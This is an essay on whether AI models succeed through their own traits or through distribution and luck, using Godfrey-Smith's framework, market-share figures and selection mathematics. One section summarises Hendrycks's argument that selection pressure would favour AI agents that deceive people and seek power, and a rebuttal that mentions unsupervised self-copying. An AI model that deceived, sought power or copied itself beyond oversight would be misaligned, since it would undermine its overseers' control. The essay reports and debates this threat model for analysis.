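# Whether AI models succeed because of their own traits or because of distribution, network effects and luck

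## The question and why it matters for AI evolution

An AI model is a trained neural network, the part of a chatbot that produces its answers. A handful of models now reach hundreds of millions of people, while most have small audiences. The popular ones may owe their position to their own traits, such as accuracy, speed or skill at writing code. They may also owe it to outside factors, such as a place on a phone's home screen, a famous name, an early start or good luck. The balance between the two matters to economists and regulators. It also bears on whether AI models are a clear case of evolution by natural selection, because the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that a population is a clear case only if success in it depends to a high degree on what its members are like.

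### How big the differences are

Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use, put OpenAI's ChatGPT at 46.4% of AI-assistant users in May 2026, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3%, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) defines the measure as unique users across mobile apps and the web, and dates ChatGPT's first fall below half to March. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts the corresponding monthly user counts at more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by its share gives about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to add up the users of every assistant. If so, a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice.

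Newer figures aren't directly comparable with these. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer cited 1.2 billion weekly users in November, and that Google said in August that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users. A weekly count is stricter because it leaves out anyone who skipped that week. Companies also count differently from outside estimators. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported 950 million monthly Gemini users in July, two months after Sensor Tower's estimate of 662 million. Claude received 11.7% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites in October, up from under 2% a year earlier, and Gemini received about a quarter during the fall.

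ChatGPT's lead looks much larger when measured by visits instead of people. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT took more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT's share is somewhat higher because the estimate excludes Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Heavier use per person explains part of the remaining difference. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, a post for Sensor Tower, put average monthly use per user at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. The top three assistant apps by total time spent in early 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek.

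### Models, versions and assistants

All of these figures describe assistants, such as ChatGPT, which are the products through which people use a model. ChatGPT runs on a model version, which is a fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that a developer releases on a particular date under a name such as GPT-4. OpenAI has replaced the version behind ChatGPT many times while the product kept its name and its users. One model can also power several assistants, as OpenAI's models have done with ChatGPT and Copilot.

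Market share is an unreliable guide to a model's merits. A version's traits stay the same after release, so if an assistant gains users between two releases, the cause is something other than a change in its model, such as problems at a rival or a deal with a phone maker.

There are also several things one might mean by a model's success:

- users, the people it reaches through one assistant or another;
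- tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, by which developers usually bill;
- running copies, the number of instances of its weights at work on servers at one time;
- derivatives, the models that other people make by training it further;
- successors, the later versions that its developer builds from it or from what it taught them.

A model's number of users can differ greatly from its number of descendants. A version with a billion users might have a single successor, while a model whose weights anyone can download could have few direct users and thousands of derivatives.

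The choice of success measure matters a good deal for an evolutionary account. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, observes that we can't talk about heritability or fitness without knowing which organism is the parent of which. A user is not a model's offspring. A running copy is closer, but it is identical to the original, so copying alone adds nothing new to the population. Derivatives and successors are the closest thing models have to offspring, because they resemble their parents but also differ from them. Users and revenue therefore count as reproductive success only indirectly, to the extent that they pay for a successor or attract people to build on the model.

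### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave perhaps the most commonly cited account of what a population needs to evolve by natural selection (Godfrey-Smith, 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) states three principles. Individuals differ in their form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

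Lewontin's principles are deliberately very general. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin added that his second principle does not specify why some variants contribute more than others, which is the question in dispute for AI models.

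A simple model of selection, the replicator dynamics, makes the omission easy to see. Take a large population of two types, A and B, whose members all copy themselves exactly at the same moment and then die. Let $p$ be the share of type A, and let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the average numbers of offspring for each type. The share of A in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

If two types, A and B, start with equal shares of a population and A has three offspring for every one of B's, A makes up 75% of the population after one generation and 90% after two. The calculation gives the same result whether A is the stronger type or happens to live where the food is.

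Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that Lewontin requires only that some individuals leave more offspring than others, which might happen by accident. Most theorists would separate such cases from natural selection and call them drift, meaning change that comes from chance differences in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of this standard distinction because accidents have ordinary physical causes too. He prefers to say that there is sometimes more of a pattern in who does well and sometimes less.

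Lewontin's heredity condition excludes some luck. The offspring of a lucky parent are not usually lucky themselves, so pure accidents create no correlation in success between generations. Placement is harder to exclude, because a new version can take over its predecessor's spot on a billion phones. Success then passes from parent to offspring, and the 1970 wording does not require it to pass through the weights.

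The three conditions do not even guarantee change. Suppose tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but their offspring tend to be a little shorter than they are. According to the textbook chapter, the two effects can cancel and leave the population as it was. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's diagnosis from his book, which is that summaries like Lewontin's are meant both to cover every genuine case of evolution by natural selection and to describe a mechanism whose workings are plain.

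### From a checklist to a scale

Godfrey-Smith's alternative is to place populations in a space with several dimensions. He calls a population Darwinian if it has the capacity to evolve by natural selection at all, and then asks how strongly it has the features that make such evolution powerful. His list, which he describes as incomplete, has five entries:

- H, the fidelity of heredity, is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
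- V, the abundance of variation, is how much the members of the population differ.
- α, competition for reproduction, is how far the members' reproductive success depends on competition with one another.
- C, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, is high when small changes in a trait make only small changes in reproductive success.
- S is how far differences in reproduction depend on the members' intrinsic character and not on outside events such as a lightning strike.

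Paradigm cases score high on the dimensions that matter for building adaptations, and they can produce new and useful structures such as eyes. Marginal cases score low on one or more of these dimensions. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book, describes what goes wrong in them. With very low H, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they accumulate. With very low C, a population gets stuck because no path of small improvements leads anywhere better. With very low S, the result is drift. The cells of the human body are an example of low S, because whether a cell has descendants in the next human generation depends on its location, in or outside the germ line (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm).

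According to Burian's (2010) review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith treats selection and drift as different regions of one space rather than as two opposed forces. In that space, extreme drift lies where heredity is faithful but C (the smoothness of the fitness landscape) and S (how much differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic traits) are low.

O'Connor doubts that populations can be placed on these axes. A fitness landscape that is moderately smooth all over and one that is half flat and half jagged could have the same average C, although evolution would go quite differently on them. Godfrey-Smith answers that the space is a heuristic device, and that perhaps only scores of high, intermediate and low make sense. The same worry applies to AI models. Companies that pay for a model by the token may choose based on quality, while phone owners may use whatever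 comes installed, and a single S for both groups would hide this difference.

### How the question reached AI

The application to AI came from an argument about safety. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*. He argued that AI systems satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and that competition will lead companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents and hand them more and more decisions. Hendrycks expected those agents to deceive people and seek power, because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures and altruism evolves only under special circumstances, such as kinship or reciprocity.

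In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept the premise but reject the conclusion. Boudry's popular post of the same title (2025) goes through the conditions. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent, and the market keeps the best systems and eliminates the rest. But Boudry and Friederich argue that these conditions are minimal, and that meeting them does not make a population a paradigm case. Hendrycks's prediction depends on selection being blind, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop and release. Domestication is a better comparison. Many dog breeds are meek because breeders wanted meek dogs and stopped aggressive ones from reproducing.

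Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their reassurance has limits. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select its systems for lethality. The two also think Hendrycks would be right to worry if AI systems ever began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources.

S is one of the dimensions in their paper, defined as the extent to which success is "not accidental but owing to the individual's characteristics". They never apply it to AI. The features they do apply are the source and size of variation, the exchange of ideas between rival developers (which tangles the lines of descent) and, above all, the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process. Direction by intelligent agents does not settle S. A breeder who picks the gentlest puppy is directing evolution based on the puppy's own traits, but someone who uses the assistant that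 came with a phone helps decide which models spread and may know nothing about the model.

Both sides of the debate assume that adopters respond to a model's traits. Hendrycks's argument depends on adopters responding to a system's effectiveness. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer in a competitive industry, partly because passengers cared about safety, and they suggest that the demands of customers and regulators could shape AI in the same way, which would require adopters to respond to safety. Boudry also writes in his post that the companies with "the best and most powerful AIs" will win the race, and he counts this among the points on which he agrees with Hendrycks. If placement and luck mostly determine adoption, the market pushes models only weakly toward either effectiveness or safety, and more depends on what developers choose to build and release.

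### Two simple answers

One answer is that the best model gets the most users. On this view, people try several assistants, or hear from others who have, and settle on the one that does their work best. Market share should then follow quality, with some delay, and a clearly better release should take users from its rivals wherever those rivals are installed.

The other answer is that the model with the best distribution wins. eMarketer interprets the Sensor Tower figures this way, noting that Gemini is built into Google Search, Gmail, Android and Chrome, and Copilot into Windows and Microsoft 365, while ChatGPT has no comparable family of products. On this view, most people use whichever model is already in the products they have, and a good model without that advantage will struggle to find users. Huang uses both answers, attributing Gemini's gains to its reach through Android and Google's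 services, and Claude's partly to rapid adoption among professionals. The same post reports a surge of ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States in March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War. Many of the people who left appeared to move to Claude, whose developer had declined to work with the Pentagon.

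## What counts as a model's own trait

Deciding whether quality or distribution explains a model's success requires a rule for which advantages belong to the model. Accuracy clearly belongs to it, unlike a place on a phone's home screen, but price, speed and a reputation for safety could be classified either way. Most of the rule comes from Godfrey-Smith's S, the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic traits. Debates in the philosophy of biology about selection and drift help with the rest.

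### What S measures

In a doctoral thesis on natural selection, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat sets out the definition of S from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book: the degree to which differences in realised fitness (the number of offspring individuals actually have) depend on differences in their intrinsic properties. A property is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on the existence or arrangement of other objects. An organism's chemical composition is intrinsic, while its location and being someone's cousin are extrinsic. Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, adds that mass is intrinsic but weight is extrinsic, because weight depends on gravity.

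A model's weights and architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) are intrinsic, and so is whatever follows from them alone, such as how many problems in a fixed set it can solve. Being the default on a phone is extrinsic. Being the best model for writing code is also extrinsic, because a model can stop being the best when a rival releases a better one, without any change in its own skill.

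Dennett and colleagues say the letter S stands, roughly, for supervenience. Success supervenes on intrinsic character if two individuals can't differ in success without also differing in character. Two identical models would do equally well if S were at its maximum, while swapping the weights of any two models wouldn't change the success of either if S were at its minimum.

### Lightning and the twins

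Suppose lightning kills a healthy animal before it can breed, while another, just as healthy, survives and has many offspring. The difference in their success comes from where each was standing. If most differences in reproductive success in a population arose this way, S would be low.

Michael Scriven gave a cleaner example in 1959. Identical twins share their genes, bodily traits and environment, but one dies childless in an accident and the other goes on to have children. Sober (2019) notes in *Fitness and the Twins* that Scriven's accident was an exploding bomb or a falling tree, and that lightning came from later versions. Since the twins are alike, only luck can explain why one left offspring and the other didn't. Many philosophers concluded that fitness is an organism's ability or propensity to reproduce, which the twins shared, and not the number of offspring it happens to have.

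Copies of an AI model can be exactly identical, whereas identical twins always differ slightly because mutations can arise in one and not the other after the egg divides. If two companies sell access to the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify) and one company has ten times as many customers, the cause must lie outside the weights.

Sober doubts that the twins show as much as philosophers have thought. Scriven said their different locations don't count, but he didn't explain why. If one twin was at the top of a mountain and the other at its foot when the lightning struck, it seems reasonable to say they differed in fitness, since living in different habitats can make otherwise similar organisms differ in their ability to survive. Even twins standing side by side are in slightly different places.

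Sober himself thinks evolutionary theory doesn't have to decide whether the twins were equally fit. It deals with the fitness of traits, which many individuals share, not of unique individuals. Estimating an organism's fitness from its one life is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. If you toss $n$ coins once each, the share of heads has a standard deviation around the coins' average bias of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.5 for one coin and about 0.016 for a thousand.

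Nobody can release a model version such as GPT-4 a hundred times to see how often it becomes famous. The success of fifty versions that are all cheap to run is better evidence that low running costs help than the success of one, as long as the fifty don't also share some outside advantage.

S avoids the dispute over the twins' fitness because it concerns only what caused the offspring they actually had. But lightning raises a different problem. Being burnt is an intrinsic property, so if we take the definition literally, the victim failed to reproduce because of an intrinsic difference. Bourrat gives a less dramatic case, in which two organisms are equally susceptible to a disease but only one catches it. That one burns fat fighting the disease and so has fewer offspring. Its amount of body fat is intrinsic, but any biologist would call the outcome bad luck.

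Bourrat's solution is to credit selection only with differences in intrinsic properties that are also invariable, meaning they stay the same over the period and range of environments in question. Having a particular gene usually qualifies. Model versions meet this requirement because their weights don't change after release, but assistants don't, because a company can alter an assistant every week.

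### Why low S is wider than drift

Philosophers and biologists agree that drift is an element of chance in evolution but agree on little else about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on genetic drift (2016).

One influential account, which Sober traces to John Beatty, Jonathan Hodge and Roberta Millstein, treats selection and drift as two kinds of sampling. Selection is discriminate sampling, in which some variants are fitter than others, while drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which some individuals reproduce more even though fitnesses are equal. Robert Brandon has argued that two organisms undergo the same selection process only if they live in the same kind of environment. By that standard, a model that comes installed on a billion phones and a model that people have to seek out may not undergo the same selection process.

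Another approach is to calculate each type's expected number of offspring and count any deviation as drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that an expected result can come about by accident. A good model might be expected to get ten million users, and then get exactly that many because a celebrity happened to mention it. In his 2007 paper, he therefore says that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait partly caused the differences in reproduction. He admits that this yes-or-no condition is crude. S, which came two years later, measures the degree of this dependence.

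Using the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties, Bourrat counts all change that comes from extrinsic differences as drift. He acknowledges that this is a very broad use of the word, but shows that it still fits the fact that drift is weaker in large populations. For example, two types of organism might land in good or bad spots regardless of their type. In a small population, one type may get most of the good spots. In a very large one, almost every member of one type in a good spot has a counterpart of the other type in an equally good spot, so the advantages cancel out.

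Default placement doesn't cancel out in this way. If a phone maker installs the same assistant on every phone it sells, that assistant has the same advantage with the billionth customer as with the first, and more customers only make its lead more certain. The advantage is extrinsic but not random. The low S of the body's cells is similar, because a cell's position inside or outside the germ line makes the same difference in every human body.

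So it makes sense to divide the causes of a model's success into three classes:

- Intrinsic traits are properties that a model has because of its weights and architecture, such as skill at mathematics.
- Systematic extrinsic factors lie outside the model and favour the same models again and again, as default placement and a famous brand do.
- Chance consists of outside events that follow no lasting pattern in which models they favour, such as an outage at a rival on the day of a launch.

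S is low whenever intrinsic traits explain little of the difference in success, whether the rest comes from systematic factors or from chance. Drift, in the usual sense, involves only chance. If everyone used whatever model came with their phone, S would be very low, but there would be almost no drift and the winners would be easy to predict.

The line between systematic factors and chance can be blurry. One flattering news story is luck, but a company that gets flattering stories about every release has a systematic advantage.

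### Doesn't all success depend on the environment?

One might object that intrinsic traits alone never explain success. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in the desert. Skill at writing Python does not help a model succeed if its users never program. If fitness always depends on both an organism and its surroundings, it may seem pointless to ask how much of it is intrinsic.

Byerly (1986), in *Fitness As a Function*, answers by separating a trait from its payoff. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but the key's shape belongs to the key. Sugar dissolves only when it meets water, but its solubility comes from its molecular structure, and it is just as soluble in a dry jar. Byerly writes the growth rate of a type $i$ as

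$$\frac{1}{N_i}\frac{dN_i}{dt} = F(N_i, A_i, E)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of individuals of that type, $A_i$ stands for their adaptive properties and $E$ for the environment. The growth rate depends on both $A_i$ and $E$, but that doesn't make $A_i$ a fact about the environment. Byerly concedes that nobody has found a way to combine an organism's adaptive properties into one overall score, so $A_i$ has to stand for a list of them.

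High S therefore requires that differences in $A_i$ account for most of the differences in success in the population's actual environment, but the traits don't have to help in every environment. Skill at Python can be a major cause of success among programmers even though it would be useless in a world without computers.

### A test in two directions

We can imagine changing $A_i$ and $E$ separately, which suggests a test. A model's channel here means everything through which it reaches people, including the app, the default settings, the price list and the brand.

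1. Keep the weights and change the channel. If adoption changes, something extrinsic matters.
2. Keep the channel and change the weights. If adoption changes, something intrinsic matters.

In practice, a model's weights and its distribution channel sometimes change separately, at least roughly. Copilot and ChatGPT have run on the same OpenAI models and drawn very different audiences. When a developer replaces the model behind an assistant overnight and leaves the rest of the product alone, the weights change while the channel stays the same.

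The test fits Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement. He suggests that the requirement might be more precise under a manipulability account of causation, in which a cause is something one could change to change its effect. Bourrat's *Natural selection and drift as individual-level causes of evolution* also uses a criterion of invariance, which concerns whether a causal relation still holds when other conditions change.

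Invariance matters here because the effect of a model's weights can depend heavily on its channel. In a hypothetical example, a strong model would get 100 million users as a phone's default and 20 million otherwise, while a weak one would get 90 million and 2 million. Better weights multiply the audience by ten among people who have to seek out a model, but add only about 11% among those who use the default. Studying only one of these groups would give a badly misleading idea of how much quality matters.

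The test also can't distinguish a systematic factor from luck if it changes the channel only once. The change has to be repeated, because a default setting should help whichever model has it every time, while a lucky break shouldn't. Changing the weights replaces all of a model's traits at once, so it can show that something in the weights matters but not which trait does.

Godfrey-Smith's paper includes a case of this second problem, in which a useless trait spreads because the individuals that have it also have a useful one. A chatty tone might spread among AI models this way if the models best at coding happened to be chatty. In the terms Byerly takes from Sober, there would be selection *of* chatty models but selection *for* coding skill. S would still be high, because coding skill is intrinsic too.

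### Hard cases

Many of the features that people mention when they explain why they use a model turn out to be partly intrinsic and partly extrinsic.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It is mostly intrinsic, because architecture and training determine how much text the model can handle well. A company can offer some users, such as free users, less than the maximum, and that restriction is part of the distribution channel.

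Speed is split more evenly between the model and the system running it. The amount of computation needed for each word is a trait of the model, but the number of words a customer receives per second also depends on the chips and on how many other customers are using them. Two companies can therefore offer the same open weights at different speeds.

Price is less clearly a model's own trait, because a seller can change it at any time without changing the weights. A model that needs less computation can be cheaper to run, and this intrinsic advantage allows a lower price. But a company with enough other income can sell a model that is expensive to run at a loss, or give it away, and that subsidy has nothing to do with the model. Explaining why a cheap model gained users therefore requires knowing what it costs to run and whether a rival would have gained just as many at the same price.

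A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before each conversation. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights, so the prompt is not one of the model's own traits, although how well the model follows it is.

Memory features, which store facts about a user and supply them in later conversations, are extrinsic as well. A company could give the same stored facts to a different model, and the user would still have a reason to stay. Both features are part of the assistant, so a study that compared assistants instead of models might reasonably count them as intrinsic. Even then, memory would be a doubtful case, because it comes from the assistant's history with a user, much as the organism's fat loss in Bourrat's example came from a history of illness.

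A licence, the set of legal terms on which a developer releases a model, may be the clearest example of an extrinsic factor, because the developer can change it without changing the model's weights. Its effect is also systematic, since a permissive licence helps a model's chances with every company that reviews licence terms. This is slightly awkward for the evolutionary account, because a licence can determine whether a model may have derivatives, which count as its offspring, yet it isn't one of the model's own traits.

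A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests can be in its weights, but its reputation for safety also depends on news coverage, advertising and the developer's conduct. The surge of ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War was a reaction to the company, and it would probably have happened whichever model the app was running. Testing whether buyers are responding to the model or its developer would require offering them the same model under another developer's name.

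A model's size is an intrinsic trait, but how much it helps the model succeed depends on the graphics cards people happen to own. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion takes up 140. Only the smaller one fits on a high-end home graphics card.

Compatibility with software tools is harder to classify. Support for a model is extrinsic if programmers add it because the model is already popular, when they wouldn't for an equally good but unknown one. A developer can also copy a popular model's architecture so that existing tools will run the new model. That architecture is intrinsic, although it makes the model compatible only because of other people's earlier choices.

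### Placement won on merit

An intrinsic advantage can lead to an extrinsic one. Suppose a phone maker tests five models and makes the most accurate one the default on every phone. Hundreds of millions of people then use that model without comparing it with others. Apple's choice of Gemini raises the question of how to count such cases.

The model's advantage is extrinsic and S is low if we look only at what keeps it ahead today, because most people would keep pressing the same button if it ran a rival's weights. If we look instead at how the model got its place, it would have lost the contest with worse weights, so the advantage is intrinsic and S is high. Bourrat's account supports looking at the history. He attributes extrinsic differences to drift only when they don't ultimately depend on intrinsic ones, and he criticises Godfrey-Smith's distinction for covering only what success depends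 on at a given moment.

History seems to be the right guide for the version that won the contest, but not necessarily for its successors. If the phone maker never runs the contest again, next year's version becomes the default without beating any competitor, and it owes its audience to its predecessor's weights, not its own. If the phone maker tests every candidate each year and is willing to switch, each version has to win the default on its own performance. S can then stay high even though hardly any phone owners choose a model themselves, because the phone maker chooses carefully for all of them.

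In a fair contest, a model that is only 1% more accurate than the runner-up might still end up on every phone. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, C is then low, because the fitness landscape is far from smooth. He links low C with drift, but Bourrat objects that if an intrinsic difference causes a difference in success, that is selection, however small the intrinsic difference. A market of winner-take-all contests could therefore have high S but be bad at building up improvements through many small steps, because its C is low.

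An extrinsic advantage can also lead to an intrinsic one. A developer whose assistant is the default on a billion phones can collect far more conversations than its rivals, and may use them to train a better successor. The successor's skill is in its weights, but it is partly a result of the predecessor's placement. Anyone who credits a model's placement to its quality should, to be consistent, also credit some of the successor's quality to the predecessor's placement. Doing so would lower S.

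## How the share due to traits can be measured

People who ask how much quality matters may mean sensitivity or share of variance. Sensitivity is how much a model's adoption would change if one of its traits changed. Share of variance is how much of the existing spread in adoption comes from differences in that trait, with spread measured in the usual way, as the average squared distance from the mean. If every model on the market were equally good, quality would explain none of the differences in adoption, even if people would quickly stop using any model that got worse.

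Suppose a straight line relates a trait $Z$ to adoption $Y$, so that one more unit of $Z$ adds $b$ to $Y$. Then $b$ is the sensitivity, and the share of variance is

$$\text{share} = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The share depends on how much models differ in the trait and on everything else that makes adoption vary. Neither of these affects $b$.

Biologists have a similar pair of measures for heritability. Godfrey-Smith describes one as the slope of the line that best predicts a trait in offspring from the same trait in their parents, and the other as the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from genes. The two numbers agree under ordinary genetic inheritance, but sensitivity and share of variance need not agree.

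### A market of four models

Imagine a market in which a good model gets 3 times as many users as a poor one with the same distribution, and strong distribution multiplies any model's users by 5. If the poor model with weak distribution has 4 units of adoption (4 million users, say), the four possible models have:

| | Strong distribution | Weak distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Good model | 60 | 12 |
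| Poor model | 20 | 4 |

Because the two factors multiply, they are easier to compare in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. When half the models have one value and half have another, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between the values. The gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for quality and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ for distribution, so the variances are 0.30 and 0.65. Quality explains 0.30 of the total variance of 0.95, or about 32%.

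In plain units, quality explains 31% of the variance and distribution explains 55%. The other 14% comes from the interaction between them, because a good model beats a poor one by 40 units when both have strong distribution but by only 8 when both have weak distribution.

Now suppose that the good models score 30 points higher than the poor ones on some test, and that the poor ones then improve until the gap is 5 points. If users respond to each point as they did before, the quality factor shrinks from 3 to $3^{5/30}$, or about 1.2, and quality's share of the variance falls from 32% to about 1%. The share falls because the models have become more alike, even though users are as sensitive to quality as before and distribution works the same way.

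Share of variance is closer to Godfrey-Smith's S, which also concerns the differences in success that actually occur. But S requires that traits cause those differences, while a share of variance can reflect a mere correlation. The share also falls when models become more alike, whereas Godfrey-Smith counts the amount of variation separately, as V. A low share could therefore mean that users ignore quality, or that they care about it a great deal but the models differ little in quality. Telling these cases apart also requires knowing the sensitivity.

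### The Price equation

Neither measure directly gives the rate at which good models take over a market. For that, biologists have an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, Z) + E_w(\Delta Z)$$

Here $Z$ is an individual's value for some trait, $\bar{Z}$ is the population average, and $\Delta\bar{Z}$ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, $w$, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, Z)$, is positive if individuals with high values of the trait tend to have more offspring. In the last term, $\Delta Z$ is the difference between an individual's value and the average value of its offspring, and $E_w$ is an average over parents, weighted by their number of offspring. That term is zero if offspring are exactly like their parents.

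To apply the equation to the four models, let $Z$ be 1 for a good model and 0 for a poor one, and treat each unit of adoption as an exact copy. (This is a simplification, since users aren't offspring.) Average adoption is 24, so the relative fitnesses are 2.5, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.17. The covariance is the average of $wZ$ minus the product of the two averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, Z) = \frac{2.5 + 0.5}{4} - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

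Good models grow from 50% of the population to 75%, or 72 of the 96 units. This is strong selection, even though quality explains less than a third of the variance in adoption.

The two results are compatible because the total variance in fitness isn't a term in the covariance. Godfrey-Smith rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. Differences in distribution can therefore add any amount of variance in fitness without slowing the rise of good models, as long as good and poor models are equally likely to have strong distribution. Models with strong distribution also gain in the example, from 50% to 83%.

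The covariance between a trait and adoption can be zero even when the trait affects adoption. Suppose small models get 10 units of adoption each because they are weak, large ones get 10 because they are slow, and medium-sized ones get 40. Adoption depends entirely on size, but the covariance is zero because adoption shows no overall tendency to rise or fall with size. Biologists call this pattern stabilising selection.

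### Why small populations mislead

If only two of the four models remain, the good one with weak distribution (12 units) and the poor one with strong distribution (20), the covariance becomes −0.125 and the good model's share falls from 50% to 37.5%. Quality still triples the audience of any model that has it, but the good model loses because its only rival has better distribution.

If a coin toss decides whether each model gets strong distribution, the poor model outsells the good one in a quarter of markets that have one of each. With five of each, the poor models together outsell the good ones in one market in 64, and with ten of each, in about one in 2,100. Luck evens out in a large population, as it did with Bourrat's good and bad spots.

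Three products have most of the users in the market for assistants, which puts it at the small end of this range. With so few competitors, one well-placed rival can reverse the effect of quality, so a single year's ranking is weak evidence about whether quality matters.

### Overlap, error and a single history

In real markets, unlike in the example, good models are often more likely than poor ones to have strong distribution, because phone makers and software companies would rather install a good model. Suppose eight out of ten good models have strong distribution but only two out of ten poor ones do. The average good model then has 50.4 units of adoption and the average poor one 7.2. Someone who ignored distribution would conclude that quality multiplies adoption by 7, when its direct effect is to multiply it by 3.

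In this version of the market, the share of variance credited to quality also depends on which factor the analyst considers first. Quality explains 72% of the variance in log adoption if it is considered before distribution, but adds only 13% if it is considered after. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages quality's contribution over both orders and gives 43%. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) uses this method to compare several influences on the growth of new firms. It is a sensible convention, but it can't show whether a model got its distribution on merit.

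Error in measuring quality lowers the estimated share due to traits. If only half the variance in a set of test scores reflects real differences in quality, a true share of 32% will look like 16%, and the other 16 percentage points will look like the effect of luck or distribution. This may not be a serious problem for general capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.93 for its capability scores among versions from the same developer, so error would shrink its estimated effect by at most 7%. Omitting a trait from the tests altogether is a bigger problem.

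History also happens only once, and even long success proves little by itself. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concludes that a firm's hundred years in business are no evidence against luck until we know how many firms started out. The same applies to a famous model, so the evidence has to include the many models that nobody remembers.

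### What different studies can identify

An experiment can separate the effects of quality and distribution by assigning one of them at random. A company could put two models behind the same app and compare how much people use each, or researchers could change people's defaults, as economists have done with search engines. The result shows how much use responds to quality or distribution for the people and conditions in the experiment. It isn't a share of variance, because random assignment removes the link between quality and distribution that exists in the market. To calculate that share, researchers would also need to know how much the models on sale differ in quality and distribution, and how strongly the two are correlated.

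Natural experiments use an outside event that changes only one factor. They show what happens in a real market, but only for the people the event affects, and few events change just one factor. For example, a new model usually arrives with a burst of publicity, so a rise in use on launch day could be due to the model, the publicity or both. Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's release of cheap models in January 2025 as a price shock. They don't treat the result as the effect of a price change, because posted prices barely moved and the same calculation gave similar answers for other eight-week periods without such an event.

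A demand model uses people's choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. It can cover a whole market and many versions, which experiments rarely can, but it relies on assumptions about how people choose. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of capability by comparing versions from the same developer, which removes any advantage that all of a developer's versions share, such as a famous name. If an unmeasured trait, such as skill at using software tools, tends to accompany capability, their estimate would also include that trait's effect. This error matters less for estimating S, since both traits are intrinsic, than for a developer deciding what to improve.

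### Do markets favour fitter firms?

Economists have long asked a similar question about companies. Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever the reason and whether or not their managers tried to maximise it. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of them planned their route.

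Alchian calls the surviving travellers lucky, and each of them is lucky to have taken the road with petrol. But luck doesn't determine which road they survive on, because only travellers with petrol can keep going. Similarly, a developer might find a good training method by accident, and the resulting model could still succeed entirely because of its traits.

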